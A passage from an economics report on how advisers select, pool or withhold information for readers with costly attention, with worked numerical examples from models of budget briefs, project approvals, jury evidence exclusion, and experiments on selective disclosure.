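| 1.5 to 2 | Exaggerating, with zeros divided between −1 and 1 | 0.167 to 0.222 | 0.222 |
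| Above 2 | No report has any effect | 0.667 | 0.667 |

Downplaying leads to rare errors of a full million, while exaggerating leads to smaller but more frequent errors. As κ rises, the adviser has to hide more of the extreme states so that the official keeps reading, and at κ = 0.857 downplaying does as much harm as exaggerating. If the prior leans toward a rise, the two-message brief should single out the rises and group "no change" with the cuts.

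The jump in the last column from 0 to 0.222 as κ passes 0.5 comes from the quadratic cost. Under that cost, the benefit of learning more along any one line of inquiry never falls relative to the effort, so the official pursues it either to the end or not at all. Real readers probably reduce their effort more gradually, so the table is a better guide to the kind of omission that helps than to the value of κ at which each kind should begin.

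An adviser will not know κ exactly. The downplaying report for κ = 0.7 makes the official only just willing to read it all, so if κ is really a little higher, the official reverts to the spoiled shortcut and the error jumps to 0.334, which is worse than with full disclosure. Hiding 20 percent of the extreme states instead of 13.5 would mean an error of 0.133 but would hold the official's attention up to a κ of 0.79. The two-message brief holds it up to 1.5, with an error of 0.167, and takes away less of the official's net payoff. An adviser who has only a rough idea of how reluctant the official is to read should prefer this brief, which reports only whether a cut is needed.

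### Yes-or-no decisions

*Persuading a Rationally Inattentive Agent* (Bloedel and Segal, 2021) gives what looks like the opposite advice. In its model with shared goals, the official approves or rejects a project whose value can range from very bad to very good. The adviser should send only a recommendation when the value is far from zero in either direction, and give the exact value when it is close to zero. The paper also describes this result in terms of stakes, with the adviser lumping intermediate-stakes and high-stakes projects together and fully revealing low-stakes ones. Bloedel still lists it as a working paper, last revised in September 2021.

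An invented example shows why. A project is equally likely to bring a gain of 0.2, 2 or 6 or a loss of 0.2, 2 or 6. The official gets the project's value by approving it and 0 by rejecting it. The official's attention cost is the Shannon cost, in units that make λ = 1. Since gains and losses are balanced, the choice rule from the previous section implies that an official who reads about a project with a gain or loss of x decides wrongly with probability 1/(1 + eˣ).

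| Report | Wrong decisions, for sizes 0.2, 2 and 6 | Average loss from mistakes | Attention cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact value of every project | 45%, 12%, 0.2% | 0.114 | 0.34 |
| Bare recommendation for every project | 6%, 6%, 6% | 0.167 | 0.46 |
| Recommendation for sizes 2 and 6, exact value for 0.2 | 45%, 1.8%, 1.8% | 0.078 | 0.40 |

When the report gives exact values, the official takes great care over projects of size 6 and rather little over those of size 2. Under the mixed report, a recommendation to approve means an average gain of 4. The official reads it with the care a gain of 4 deserves, and so makes far fewer mistakes about projects of size 2 and only slightly more about those of size 6. According to Bloedel, this is why the policy raises both the official's total attention and the quality of the decisions.

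If the adviser also pools the projects of size 0.2 with the others, a recommendation means an average gain of only 2.7. The official takes it less seriously and spends effort on projects where a mistake hardly matters. Of the three reports, this one draws the most total attention but leads to the worst decisions. An adviser should therefore not judge a brief by how long the official spends on it.

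The cost of attention determines whether a project counts as a close call. If λ doubles to 2, the average loss on the projects of sizes 2 and 6 is 0.48 with a bare recommendation and 0.41 when the official sees the exact values, so the adviser should now disclose everything. Bloedel and Segal find that the best report generally tends to become more informative as attention becomes costlier. In the budget example, by contrast, the adviser discloses less as attention becomes costlier.

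The two prescriptions differ mainly because the official is making different decisions. For a yes-or-no decision, the official does not need to know whether a good project is worth 2 or 6, so the adviser can hide the size without directly causing mistakes. An official who sets a budget does need to know the size, so any message that hides it leads to errors even when the official reads it perfectly. The adviser accepts those errors only because hiding the size prevents worse ones.

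The form of the attention cost also matters, but less than one might expect. When a report involves no randomizing, the Shannon cost of learning the message equals the Shannon cost of learning about the state through that message, so the six-project example would come out the same under either interpretation. Downplaying involves randomizing, because the adviser hides some needed cuts and not others. This makes it less attractive for a written brief, which the official has to decipher, than for a data archive.

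A designer should first ask whether the official is deciding to approve something or setting an amount. A brief for approvals can give clear cases a one-line verdict and use its space on the close ones, but the same layout would hide information the official needs to set an amount.

### When the adviser cannot commit

All these reports assume that the adviser keeps to the rule. Bloedel and Segal show that even an adviser who shares the official's goals can have a reason to depart from it. Suppose the adviser rightly wants the official to approve a project worth 0.2. If the adviser reports the true value, the official will hardly look at the message and will reject the project 45 percent of the time. The message that the official associates with a value of 6 almost guarantees approval, so the adviser is tempted to send it instead, for this and every other good project.

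The official will expect this and stop believing the stated sizes, just as office workers stop believing "urgent" flags when every message carries one. Without commitment, the adviser can convey at most whether the value is positive or negative, and therefore which decision is right. In the example with six projects, the adviser then gives only a bare recommendation for each one. The average loss is 0.167, which is more than twice the loss under the mixed report and also higher than under full disclosure.

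Downplaying fails for a similar reason. When the rule requires the adviser to report a needed rise as "no change", the adviser knows that the truthful message would lead to the right budget in that case, so even an honest adviser will be tempted to send it. To keep such rules credible, an organization can define the categories in advance, for example by defining "clear approval" as a benefit of at least twice the cost, and have someone else check a sample of the verdicts against that definition.

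### Keeping evidence from a jury

Judges in common-law countries have long withheld information from the jurors who must decide a case. Rule 403 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence lets a judge exclude relevant evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value as proof. Jeremy Bentham attacked exclusion at length in 1827, and its usual defenders reply that juries misjudge certain kinds of evidence. Lester, Persico and Visschers (2012), in *Information Acquisition and the Exclusion of Evidence in Trials*, offer a defense that holds even if jurors reason well, provided that evidence takes effort to understand.

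In one example, a juror must decide whether a car was going faster than 50 miles an hour. Before hearing any evidence, the juror thinks every speed from 0 to 100 equally likely. A wrong verdict lowers the juror's payoff by 100. An easy piece of evidence, which takes 5 in effort, establishes whether the speed was below 20. A hard piece, which takes 35, establishes whether it was between 10 and 50.

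| Evidence the juror considers | Chance of a wrong verdict | Juror's net payoff |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | −50 |
| Easy piece only | 30% | −35 |
| Hard piece only | 10% | −45 |
| Both | 0 | −40 |

The juror considers only the easy piece. If the judge excludes it, the juror turns to the hard piece, since −45 is better than −50, and the chance of a wrong verdict falls from 30 percent to 10. The judge needs to know only how informative each piece is on average and how much work it takes, not what the evidence will reveal in this trial.

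Improving the easy evidence can make verdicts less accurate. If the easy piece establishes only whether the speed was below 10, it is so weak on its own that the juror prefers to consider both pieces, and the verdict is always right. If it also picks out speeds between 10 and 20, at no extra effort, the juror will stop there. The judge can then do no better than exclude the improved evidence and accept a 10 percent chance of error. For the same reason, a juror who learns more from the easy evidence may reach worse verdicts. A well-written executive summary can likewise lead an official to a worse decision if it is just good enough to make the annex seem unnecessary.

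Lester and colleagues also find that exclusion cannot help when every piece of evidence is worth more in combination with the others and considering one piece makes the rest no harder to consider. In their example, a defendant is accused of belonging to the Japanese mafia, whose members sometimes cut off a little finger as a penance. The defendant's ethnicity and missing finger each prove almost nothing alone, but together they are some evidence of membership. By contrast, a toll record and a parking ticket that both place a defendant in New York are substitutes, because each adds little for someone who has seen the other. Leaving an item out of a brief can improve a decision only if the item is a partial substitute for something better that the official would read in its absence. Removing one step of a connected argument gives the official less reason to read the remaining steps.

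The verdict on the car has only two possible right answers, and Lester and colleagues give another case for exclusion in which the defendant is simply guilty or innocent. Both are consistent with the theorem about two states, which applies to an official who can take in any part of the information, with an effort that depends only on how far beliefs move. Jurors instead face separate exhibits, each with its own fixed effort. Many briefs are closer to the trial, since they consist of a summary, a few tables and an annex that the official either opens or does not. For such briefs, some information may be worth leaving out even when the question is simply whether something is good or bad.

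The experiments that Lester and colleagues cite support their assumption about effort more than their conclusion about exclusion. For example, Weinstock and Flaton (2004) found that jurors who are surer of their verdict are less inclined to consider further evidence. This is consistent with a juror stopping after the easy piece, but it does not show that the juror would turn to the hard piece if the easy one were missing. An actual juror might give up instead, since the difference between −45 and −50 is not large.

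*Statistical evidence and the problem of robust litigation* justifies exclusion on other grounds, namely the motives of whoever presents the evidence. It describes a litigant who has private information and can choose whether to disclose a piece of hard evidence. If the private information is strong enough compared with what the evidence seems to prove, the evidence may mislead the court.

### Is this paternalism?

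In each of these examples, the omission lowers the reader's own net payoff. It falls from −0.378 to −0.451 for the official in the budget example and from −35 to −45 for the juror. The official who approves projects also loses, because the mixed report reduces the loss from mistakes by 0.036 but increases the loss from attention by 0.067. The same would hold with other numbers, because a reader with full disclosure could have ignored whatever the adviser would leave out but chose to use it.

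Lester and colleagues deny that their judge is paternalistic. A paternalist overrules people for their own good, whereas the judge makes jurors work harder for the good of the defendant and the public, to whom the effort of a few jurors is negligible. An adviser can use the same defense when the official decides on behalf of others. As a rough test, let W be the importance of the decision to everyone affected, including the official, as a multiple of its importance to the official alone. An omission is worth the extra effort if W times the improvement in the decision exceeds the increase in the attention cost. This requires a W above 1.5 in the trial and, in the budget example, above 1.55 for the downplaying report and 1.4 for the two-message brief. A public budget should pass easily, because it matters far more to the public than to the official who sets it. W is close to 1 for a patient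 deciding about their own treatment, so the patient's adviser can't use this defense.

Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei (2019) note in *Online Appendix for “Attention Management”* that an adviser who gives some weight to the official's attention cost can still limit the search to reports that the official will read in full. This adviser would score each report differently from one who ignores that cost.

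Even when W is large, filtering has two practical limits. It works only while the adviser controls access to the whole file, because the official prefers that file and will use it if a colleague or a search engine can supply it. And unless the rule is public, an official who is told "no change" about a budget that the adviser knows should rise will feel deceived. In the models, the official knows the rule and reads "no change" as a 79 percent chance of no change, so the honest wording is "probably no change".

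The models also leave out the most ordinary benefit of a filter, which is that it saves search time. They assume that an official with several thousand pages can find any part of them without effort, and that only absorbing the content takes effort. A real official has to search, and an adviser can do the searching without withholding anything. Simon had this kind of filter in mind. If the adviser keeps the whole file one click away, the official saves time and can still overrule the selection. But the official can then also go back to the shortcut, so an adviser who wants to change what the official reads, and not just save time, has to restrict access to the file somewhat.

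## What a biased adviser shows a reader with little attention

In the free-attention example, the biased adviser's best report gets 60 projects in 100 approved, but an official for whom reading takes any effort will not open it. To get any approvals, the adviser has to make the report worth opening by rating fewer bad projects favorably.

### Making the report worth opening

A short calculation, original to this report, gives the number of bad projects the adviser must give up. The prior probability of a good project is still 0.3. The official gains 1/2 from approving a good project, loses 1/2 from approving a bad one, and gets 0 from rejecting. These stakes are half those in the earlier road examples, which keeps the sums simple because an official who believes a project is good with probability μ expects μ − 0.5 from approving it. Reading is all-or-nothing and lowers the official's payoff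 by λ. An official who does not read rejects.

Suppose the favorable message arrives with probability q and leads to a posterior of μ. The official approves after that message and rejects otherwise, so the official will read only if

q(μ − 0.5) ≥ λ.

Here qμ is the probability that a project is good and the adviser calls it favorable, which cannot exceed 0.3. It follows that q/2 is at most 0.3 − λ, and so

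q ≤ 0.6 − 2λ.

To reach this limit, the adviser puts every good project in the favorable pile and adds bad ones until the official is barely willing to read.

| Reading cost λ | Approved, of 100 projects | Bad projects among them | Correct decisions | Official's gain from better decisions | Gain minus reading cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 30 | 70 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 50 | 20 | 80 | 0.05 | 0 |
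| 0.10 | 40 | 10 | 90 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.15 | 30 | 0 | 100 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Above 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 70 | 0 | 0 |

At λ = 0.15 the adviser has to disclose everything. At higher values of λ, even a full report is not worth the effort of reading, so the official doesn't read it and rejects every project.

The official makes better decisions as λ rises toward 0.15, but the official's net gain, shown in the last column, stays at zero. If it were positive, the adviser could recommend another bad project and the official would still read the report. Dall'Ara makes the same point by contradiction, since an adviser who could disregard the reading cost would choose the free-attention report, which the official would not read. With an honest adviser who disclosed everything, an official with a reading cost of 0.05 would have a net gain of 0.10, but the biased adviser uses up that gain by getting 20 bad projects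 approved.

### When the official can skim

An official who can choose to take in only part of a report is harder to exploit. *Persuasion under costly learning* (2021), by Dong Wei, a co-author of *Attention Management*, studies this case with a seller who tries to persuade a buyer. The buyer can process less information than the seller provides, and the effort this takes depends on what the buyer learns about the product.

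In the road example, let the attention cost be 0.2 × (posterior − 0.3)², averaged over the posteriors the official reaches. The adviser sends an unfavorable message that proves a project bad, and a favorable one that leads to a posterior of h. The official can save effort by letting a few favorable messages pass as unfavorable. Each one treated this way forgoes an expected gain of h − 0.5. It also saves 0.2h² in effort, by the rule for merging messages in the budget example, because the official no longer has to tell a posterior of h from a posterior of 0. The official therefore absorbs the whole report only if

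h − 0.5 ≥ 0.2h².

The lowest posterior that satisfies this is about 0.564. The favorable pile contains all the good projects, so the probability of approval is 0.3/0.564, or about 0.53, compared with 0.6 when attention is free.

The next table repeats the calculation for other values of k, the number that multiplies the squared change in belief.

| k | Posterior after unfavorable and favorable messages | Approved, of 100 | Correct decisions | Official's net gain | Net gain with full disclosure |
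|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 and 0.50 | 60 | 70 | 0 | 0.150 |
| 0.2 | 0 and 0.56 | 53 | 77 | 0.018 | 0.108 |
| 0.4 | 0 and 0.69 | 43 | 87 | 0.036 | 0.066 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 and 0.70 | 20 | 78 | 0.008 | 0.010 |
| 1.25 or more | None, as the official does not read | 0 | 70 | 0 | 0 |

As the official becomes more reluctant to read, the adviser makes the good news more reliable. Once k passes about 0.41, the adviser also makes the bad news less conclusive, because the official no longer cares to be certain that a project is bad. The official's accuracy therefore rises and then falls. Wei's general results for two states and two actions have the same pattern. The seller distorts information less than when learning takes no effort, and is always worse off with a less attentive buyer, but the amount the buyer learns does not consistently rise or fall as learning takes more effort.

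An official who can skim gets a small net gain from the report, unlike one who must read all of it or none. The all-or-nothing reader will accept any report that is worth at least the total effort of reading it. But an official who can skim will skip any part that isn't worth the effort, so the adviser has to make every part worthwhile, which makes the whole report worth more than the effort of reading it.

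### Why a bare recommendation fails

In both calculations the adviser needs only two messages, in effect "approve" and "reject". Economists normally assume that two are enough. If an official would approve after some messages and reject after others, the adviser can just recommend the resulting decision, and the official has no reason to disobey. Bloedel and Segal explain in the abstract of a talk for Caltech's *Center for Social Information Sciences (CSIS) Seminar* that this obedience principle fails when the official has to work out what the adviser is saying, because the official would sometimes ignore the recommendation.

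Suppose an official skims a detailed message about a certain kind of project and approves such projects 70 percent of the time. Whether the adviser can get the same result by randomly recommending approval 70 percent of the time depends on how the model measures the official's effort. With the Shannon cost, learning the recommendation itself takes effort, and full attention to it is never worthwhile, so the official rejects some projects the adviser recommends approving. In Wei's model the substitution works, because effort depends only on what the official learns about the project, and the randomness adds nothing to that.

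Bloedel and Segal's adviser can therefore influence both the decision that each message suggests and how carefully the official reads it. With only two states, the solution resembles Wei's. In slides for a 2019 workshop at New York University, Bloedel and Segal show that an adviser who wants approval regardless of the facts discloses more than if attention took no effort, to attract the official's attention. They also stress that the official's whole pattern of response depends on the report. If the adviser adds bad projects to the favorable pile, the official reads every message less carefully, including those the adviser did not change.

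### Detail that leads to useful mistakes

With more than two states, the adviser can also choose how finely to describe the bad projects. Bloedel and Segal find that when the adviser and the official disagree, the adviser may describe in detail exactly the projects the official would want to reject. Bloedel says this detail "distracts" the reader and makes mistakes more likely, such as buying a low-quality product from an online retailer that wants revenue.

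Telling an official more about a bad project can help to get it approved. The following new example shows how. Of 100 projects, 15 bring a gain of 3, 15 a gain of 1, 35 a loss of 1 and 35 a loss of 4. The official gets the project's value by approving it and 0 by rejecting it, and has a Shannon cost of attention with λ = 1. The adviser wants only to maximize the number of approvals.

| Report | Good projects approved, of 30 | Bad projects approved, of 70 | Total approved | Official's net payoff per project |
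|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful one-word verdict, "good" or "bad" | 20.2 | 1.6 | 21.7 | 0.105 |
| Exact value of every project | 19.7 | 3.7 | 23.5 | 0.158 |
| Exact losses, but one message for all gains | 21.6 | 4.2 | 25.8 | 0.128 |

When the adviser says only "bad", the average loss is 2.5, and the official takes enough care to approve only about 2 percent of those projects. When the adviser states the exact losses, the official concentrates on avoiding projects with a loss of 4 and approves fewer than 1 percent of them. But wrongly approving a project with a loss of 1 does little harm, so the official approves about 11 percent of those. The additional approvals of projects with a loss of 1 far outnumber the additional rejections of projects with a loss of 4.

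The adviser does best, to within rounding, with the report in the last row. This is *upper censorship*: the adviser reveals every state below a cutoff and sends the same message for all states above it. Here the cutoff falls between the losses and the gains. If the official had no attention cost, the adviser could do much better, getting about 71 approvals, by sending the same message for the gains, all the losses of 1 and a few of the losses of 4. An official with the attention cost assumed here would reject everything without looking at that report.

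Upper censorship works because the Shannon cost makes the official's chance of approving an S-shaped function of the value the adviser announces. The curve steepens as the value rises from very low levels and flattens out near the top. Where it is steepening, the adviser does better by announcing values separately. On the curve for the last report, separate messages for losses of 1 and 4 lead to approval 11.3 and 0.6 percent of the time, or 6 percent on average, whereas a single message for an average loss of 2.5 would lead to approval less than 3 percent of the time. The adviser should instead combine values into one message where the curve is flattening. Gains of 1 and 3, announced separately, would lead to approval 49 and 87 percent of the time, or 68 percent on average, compared with 72 percent for one message announcing an average gain of 2.

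The same argument holds for a reader who absorbs everything, provided the adviser's payoff has a similar shape. In *Censorship as optimal persuasion*, Kolotilin, Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk proved that upper censorship is best for every prior if and only if the adviser's marginal payoff is quasi-concave, meaning that once the payoff curve begins to flatten, it never steepens again. They also found that the adviser should reveal less if the curve shifts left, as it does when readers become easier to convince. They applied the result to governments that censor the media.

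When the official is inattentive, changing the report moves the curve, so an adviser who treats the curve as fixed will misjudge the outcome. Suppose the adviser in the example moves the losses of 1 into the favorable pile, which lowers that pile's average value from 2 to about 0.4. The official would then stop reading and there would be no approvals, whereas the old curve would give 22.

The adviser's best report harms the official less in this example than the word "distracts" suggests. Compared with the one-word verdict, it nearly triples the number of bad projects approved and raises wrong decisions from 11 to 13 in 100. But the added mistakes do little harm, and the official's net payoff is higher, at 0.128 instead of 0.105. The extra detail about losses can't hurt the official, who can always ignore it. The payoff is below the 0.158 available with exact values because the report gives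 the same message for all the gains.

An official can use this to tell the two kinds of adviser apart, at least when both follow Bloedel and Segal's prescriptions for an approval decision. An adviser who shares the official's goals gives a plain verdict on clearly good or clearly bad projects and exact values for close cases, including projects barely worth approving. A biased adviser carefully grades the projects that should be rejected but never identifies one that is barely worth approving. A brief that discusses the weaknesses of rejected projects at length may look balanced, so the official should check whether it also ranks the projects it recommends.

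### When the adviser does not know the reader

So far the adviser has known how reluctant the official is to read and how good a project must be to win approval. Real advisers usually write for several officials, or for one whose habits they can only guess. In a paper revised in March 2026, Dall'Ara assumes that only the official knows these two facts. A project has a value between 0 and 1, and each official approves it if its expected value is above a personal cutoff c. Each official also has a personal reading cost, and reading is again all-or-nothing. The adviser knows only how cutoffs and costs are distributed among officials.

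Dall'Ara distinguishes whether officials read a report (the *extensive margin*) from what they do after reading it (the *intensive margin*). An adviser who adds bad projects to the favorable pile may gain on the intensive margin, since readers approve more often, but lose on the extensive margin, since fewer officials read the report.

Only officials with cutoffs near the prior average read. If all values between 0 and 1 are equally likely, an unread project has an expected value of 0.5. An official with a cutoff of 0.5 is undecided and gains the most from full disclosure, 0.125. An official with a cutoff of 0.3 would approve the project unread, and one with a cutoff of 0.7 would reject it unread. Full disclosure is worth only 0.045 to each of them because it changes their decisions less often. If reading costs 0.045, only officials with cutoffs between 0.3 and 0.7 read. More lenient officials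 approve without reading, and stricter ones reject.

Dall'Ara proves that upper censorship is again optimal if the distribution of cutoffs has a single peak whose location doesn't depend on the reading cost. If every official read the report, the share who approve at an expected value of x would be the share with cutoffs below x. As x increases, that share rises faster and faster up to the peak and then more and more slowly, giving the same S-shape as before. The curve here comes from differences between officials, whereas in Bloedel and Segal's model it comes from one official's lapses of attention.

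Costly reading adds a second effect that works in the same direction. If the adviser makes the report more informative for officials with a certain cutoff, more of them read it, and their beliefs spread out further. An adviser who wants to spread out beliefs at low values can therefore be more informative there without losing readers.

A small reading cost also leads the adviser to disclose more. In a new numerical example, values are again equally likely, and the density of cutoffs rises linearly to a peak at 0.64, then falls linearly to zero at 1. With no reading cost, the adviser reveals every value below 0.40 and pools the rest. With a reading cost of 0.03, the adviser reveals every value below 0.48. This raises the average value behind the favorable message from 0.70 to 0.74, so officials with cutoffs up to 0.68 read the report. Under the old report, officials with cutoffs above 0.65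 would have stopped reading. Dall'Ara proves that the adviser discloses more when the reading cost is small, but not that disclosure keeps increasing as the cost grows.

All of this assumes that people read more when a report contains more information. Dall'Ara cites evidence that consumers become more aware of products whose advertisements are more informative, but concedes that this may no longer hold once people are overloaded. Officials with several thousand pages to read may already be overloaded.

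### One report does as well as a menu

Dall'Ara proves that an adviser with many different readers can do as well with a single report as with a menu of tailored ones, provided the readers act in their own interest. For example, if officials answer a briefing system's questions about their standards in their own interest, giving each a matching report gains the adviser nothing over giving them all the right single report.

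Suppose the menu has two reports, one on whether a project's value is below 0.3 and the other on whether it is above 0.7. An official with a cutoff of 0.4 chooses the first because it identifies projects to reject, and an official with a cutoff of 0.6 chooses the second because it identifies projects to approve. The adviser could instead send everyone a single report with three grades: below 0.3, between 0.3 and 0.7, and above 0.7. The first official would still reject only the bottom grade, and the second would still approve only the top grade. Neither gains from the extra detail, so each finds reading exactly as worthwhile as under the menu.

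The general proof extends this idea. A report's value to an official depends on a single number that measures how informative the report is at that official's cutoff. An official choosing from a menu takes the report with the highest number. Dall'Ara plots each report's numbers as a curve over all possible cutoffs and takes the highest curve at every point. The resulting outline always corresponds to a feasible report, which leads every official to the same effort and decision as the menu.

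The theorem does not cover an adviser who already knows each official's type. In the road project with all-or-nothing reading, suppose that half of the officials have a reading cost of 0.05 and half a cost of 0.15. An adviser who can tell them apart sends each the report from the earlier table, gets approval rates of 0.5 and 0.3, and leaves both kinds of official with no net gain. An adviser who cannot tell them apart must choose between a report that only the low-cost officials read, for an average approval rate of 0.25, and full disclosure, which everyone reads, for a rate of 0.3. The adviser therefore discloses everything, and the low-cost officials have a net gain of 0.10. They get this gain because the adviser does not know their reading cost, and they would lose it if a system logged how long each official spent on every page.

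### When the adviser also wants attention for its own sake

Some advisers benefit from being read, whatever the reader then decides. Dall'Ara's example is a dictator who owns the state's media and collects the advertising revenue. The dictator's payoff is 1 if the reader takes the desired action, plus γ times the reader's effort, where γ is the value of attention.

This gives the adviser a reason to split the favorable values into two groups. Dall'Ara shows that, if reading takes all readers the same effort and enough of them start out hard to persuade, the adviser can do no better than to use two cutoffs. Under this policy, which Dall'Ara calls *bi-upper censorship*, the adviser reveals every value below the lower cutoff, sends one message for values between the cutoffs, and sends another for values above the higher one.

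Suppose again that all values between 0 and 1 are equally likely and that the adviser sends the same favorable message for every project above 0.4. Those projects average 0.7, so an official with a cutoff of 0.8 will never act on the message and has no reason to read it. If the adviser sends a separate top message for projects above 0.8, the projects it covers average 0.9. Reading is then worth 0.2 × (0.9 − 0.8), or 0.02, to the strict official, who will read if the effort is less than that. The adviser gains a larger audience but loses some approvals, because projects between 0.4 and 0.8 now get a middle message and average only 0.6, so officials with cutoffs between 0.6 and 0.7 no longer approve them.

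An adviser who wants attention may give readers more useful information than one who wants only approval. This holds when readers decide whether to read based on how much the report will improve their decisions, so it does not apply to a news feed that holds people's attention with something other than useful information.

### Does inattention protect the reader?

In several of these models, a biased adviser has to tell an inattentive reader more than an attentive one. *When competence hurts* (Franaszek, 2018) derives a related result from a different mechanism. How clearly a message comes through depends on the sender's effort, the complexity of the subject and the receiver's competence. A muddled message may just mean that the subject is complex, so the receiver need not take it as bad news, and senders can hide bad news by being unclear. A more competent receiver can then get less information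 and a lower payoff than a slightly less competent one. These results do not establish that busy officials have little to fear from biased advisers.

The all-or-nothing calculation suggests otherwise. As the effort of reading the brief rises from 0 to 0.15, the official goes from 70 correct decisions in 100 to 100, but the added effort cancels the whole gain. Only people who do not have to read the brief benefit, such as the public when the decision is about a road. A patient deciding about their own treatment would gain nothing. The skimming official gains at most about 0.037, when k is near 0.41. With an honest adviser, an official with the same k would gain about 0.064.

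The protection ends once the reading cost passes 0.15. Beyond that point, the adviser cannot make the report worth opening, and the official goes back to 70 correct decisions. The same failure happens at a lower reading cost if the adviser underestimates that cost. If the adviser prepares the report for a reading cost of 0.05 and the actual cost is 0.06, the official rejects every project, including the 30 good ones.

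A more serious problem is that the official in all these examples rejects whatever he or she has not read. Suppose instead that 60 projects in 100 are good, so the official approves all 100 unread and the biased adviser says nothing. If a law requires full disclosure, reading the report lets the official avoid the 40 bad projects, which is worth 0.4 × 1/2, or 0.2. An official with a reading cost below 0.2 reads the report and rejects the bad projects. An official with a cost of 0.25 still approves all 100 unread, which is the outcome the adviser wants and the law was meant to prevent.

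The default also determines whether the adviser wants the brief to be easy to read. When unread projects are rejected, each 0.01 increase in the reading cost loses the adviser two approvals in 100, so even a biased adviser will write clearly, and clear writing is not evidence of good faith. When unread projects are approved, the adviser wants the disclosure to be as tiring to read as possible and so has a motive to overload the reader deliberately. Bloedel notes that, for some forms of the attention cost, an adviser can gain by making the language simpler or more complex without changing the information.

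An organization that cannot make its officials read more can still choose what happens to proposals that nobody reads. If unread proposals lapse, an adviser who wants them approved has to provide information reliable enough to be worth the official's attention. Under a "no objection" procedure, where a proposal goes ahead unless someone objects by a deadline, the same adviser does best when the official is too busy to look.

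## Selecting evidence and burying it in volume

The biased advisers considered so far committed to a reporting rule in advance. Most real advisers make no such commitment. They already know how the road project looks, and they have many genuine documents about it and choose which to hand over. They can mislead the official without writing anything false, either by handing over only the most favorable documents or by handing over so many that the official never reaches the least favorable ones.

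### Picking the best items from a large pool

How much a favorable document proves depends on how many others the adviser could have sent instead. *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a game based on a 1981 model by the economist Paul Milgrom. An urn is red or yellow with equal probability. The adviser sees its color and N lettered balls drawn from it, and may show the reader up to K of them.

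| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red urn | 45% | 25% | 20% | 10% |
| Yellow urn | 10% | 20% | 25% | 45% |

The reader then states the probability that the urn is red, and earns more for being accurate. The adviser earns more the higher the stated probability is, whatever the urn's actual color, but cannot report made-up balls.

Suppose the adviser may show one ball and shows an A. If the adviser had only that ball, the probability of a red urn is 0.45/(0.45 + 0.10), or 0.82. If the adviser picked the best of ten, the A is weaker evidence because ten balls from a yellow urn include at least one A 65 percent of the time. The probability is then 0.60. With 50 balls from either urn, almost every adviser has an A to show, so the A is almost no evidence of a red urn and the probability is 0.50. Three As are still strong evidence if they come from a pool of ten (0.93), but not if they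 come from a pool of 50 (0.53).

A larger pool can sometimes help the reader. In theory, an adviser who shows three balls conveys more when choosing them from ten than when there are only three. Ten balls from a yellow urn seldom include three As, and a lower letter becomes a clearer sign of a yellow urn because an adviser with a red one would usually have had a higher letter to show.

The experiment had 414 students from Columbia and New York University, half of them advisers and half readers. Each played 30 rounds with changing partners under one of six combinations of K and N, which everyone knew. The results come from the last 15 rounds.

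When the pool was no larger than the number of balls they could show, advisers held back about a third of the balls. With larger pools, they showed nearly as many as the rules allowed, but chose carefully. When advisers could show only one ball, its average score rose from 2.3 with a pool of one to 3.6 with a pool of 50, on a scale from 4 for an A to 1 for a D or a blank. Across all six combinations, 56 percent of advisers made the most favorable selection in at least four rounds out of five.

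A minority of advisers, however, showed their best balls when the urn was red but held them back when it was yellow, often showing their worst instead. Farina and colleagues call these advisers deception-averse. Such advisers made up 17 percent of those who showed three balls from 50, and they earned about 51 points a round, compared with 65 for those who selected ruthlessly. Largely because of them, readers got more information than the theory predicts.

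The next table gives the correlation between the urn's color and the reader's stated probability. The correlation is 0 if the reader learns nothing and 1 if the reader always knows the color. The "ideal reader" responds perfectly to what the advisers in the experiment actually did.

| Balls shown | Theory | Ideal reader | Actual readers | Actual readers' average overestimate, in percentage points |
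|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 from 1 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.31 | 7 |
| 1 from 10 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.26 | 12 |
| 1 from 50 | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.23 | 10 |
| 3 from 3 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 5 |
| 3 from 10 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.62 | 5 |
| 3 from 50 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.15 | 12 |

Readers allowed for selection, but not enough. After a single A, their average answer was 0.82 when the pool was one ball and 0.64 when it was 50. When the pool grew to 50, readers marked down equally favorable messages by 17 points with one ball and 28 points with three. The advisers' behavior justified markdowns of 26 and 43 points, so readers made about two-thirds of the correction they should have made. Farina and colleagues show that a mixture of fully skeptical readers and readers who take evidence at face value would produce this pattern.

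Unlike these readers, who knew the size of the pool, an official seldom knows how many studies an adviser had to choose from, and probably corrects for the selection even less. Officials therefore have reason to ask how many studies there were, as well as whether the ones in the brief are genuine.

### Checking one claim out of several

Jacob Glazer and Ariel Rubinstein studied a reader who can check only one aspect of a case before accepting or rejecting it. In their 2004 paper the reader chooses which aspect to check, and in their 2006 paper the adviser chooses which one to reveal.

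Burdea, Montero and Sefton (2018) turned both versions into a card game in *Communication with Partially Verifiable Information*. The adviser holds two cards, each equally likely to be any number from 1 to 9. The reader should accept if the cards add up to at least 11, but the adviser always wants the reader to accept. The adviser says what both cards are, truthfully or not, and the reader sees one of the cards.

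If the reader chooses the card, the best rule is to look at the one with the higher claimed value and accept only if the claim is true and the card is at least 7. If the adviser chooses, they show the higher card, and the reader again accepts if it is at least 7. Both procedures accept the 45 of 81 hands that contain a 7, 8 or 9. They wrongly accept 12 hands, such as 7 and 1, and wrongly reject 3, such as 6 and 5, so the reader is right 81 percent of the time. A reader who ignored the claims and looked at either card would be right 75 percent of the time. In theory, the reader loses nothing by letting the adviser choose, because the reader can infer that the hidden card is no higher than the one shown.

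Burdea and colleagues ran the game with 192 students in Nottingham. Advisers lied about roughly 80 percent of the bad hands. When they claimed a good hand and could choose which card to show, they showed the higher one 96 percent of the time. Readers who could choose checked the higher claim only 65 percent of the time. Even so, readers were right 78.2 percent of the time when they chose the card and 76.7 percent when the adviser did, a difference that was not statistically significant. In a second version, where the cards had to add up to only 9, readers were right 87.2 and 83.0 percent of the time, and the difference was not significant either.

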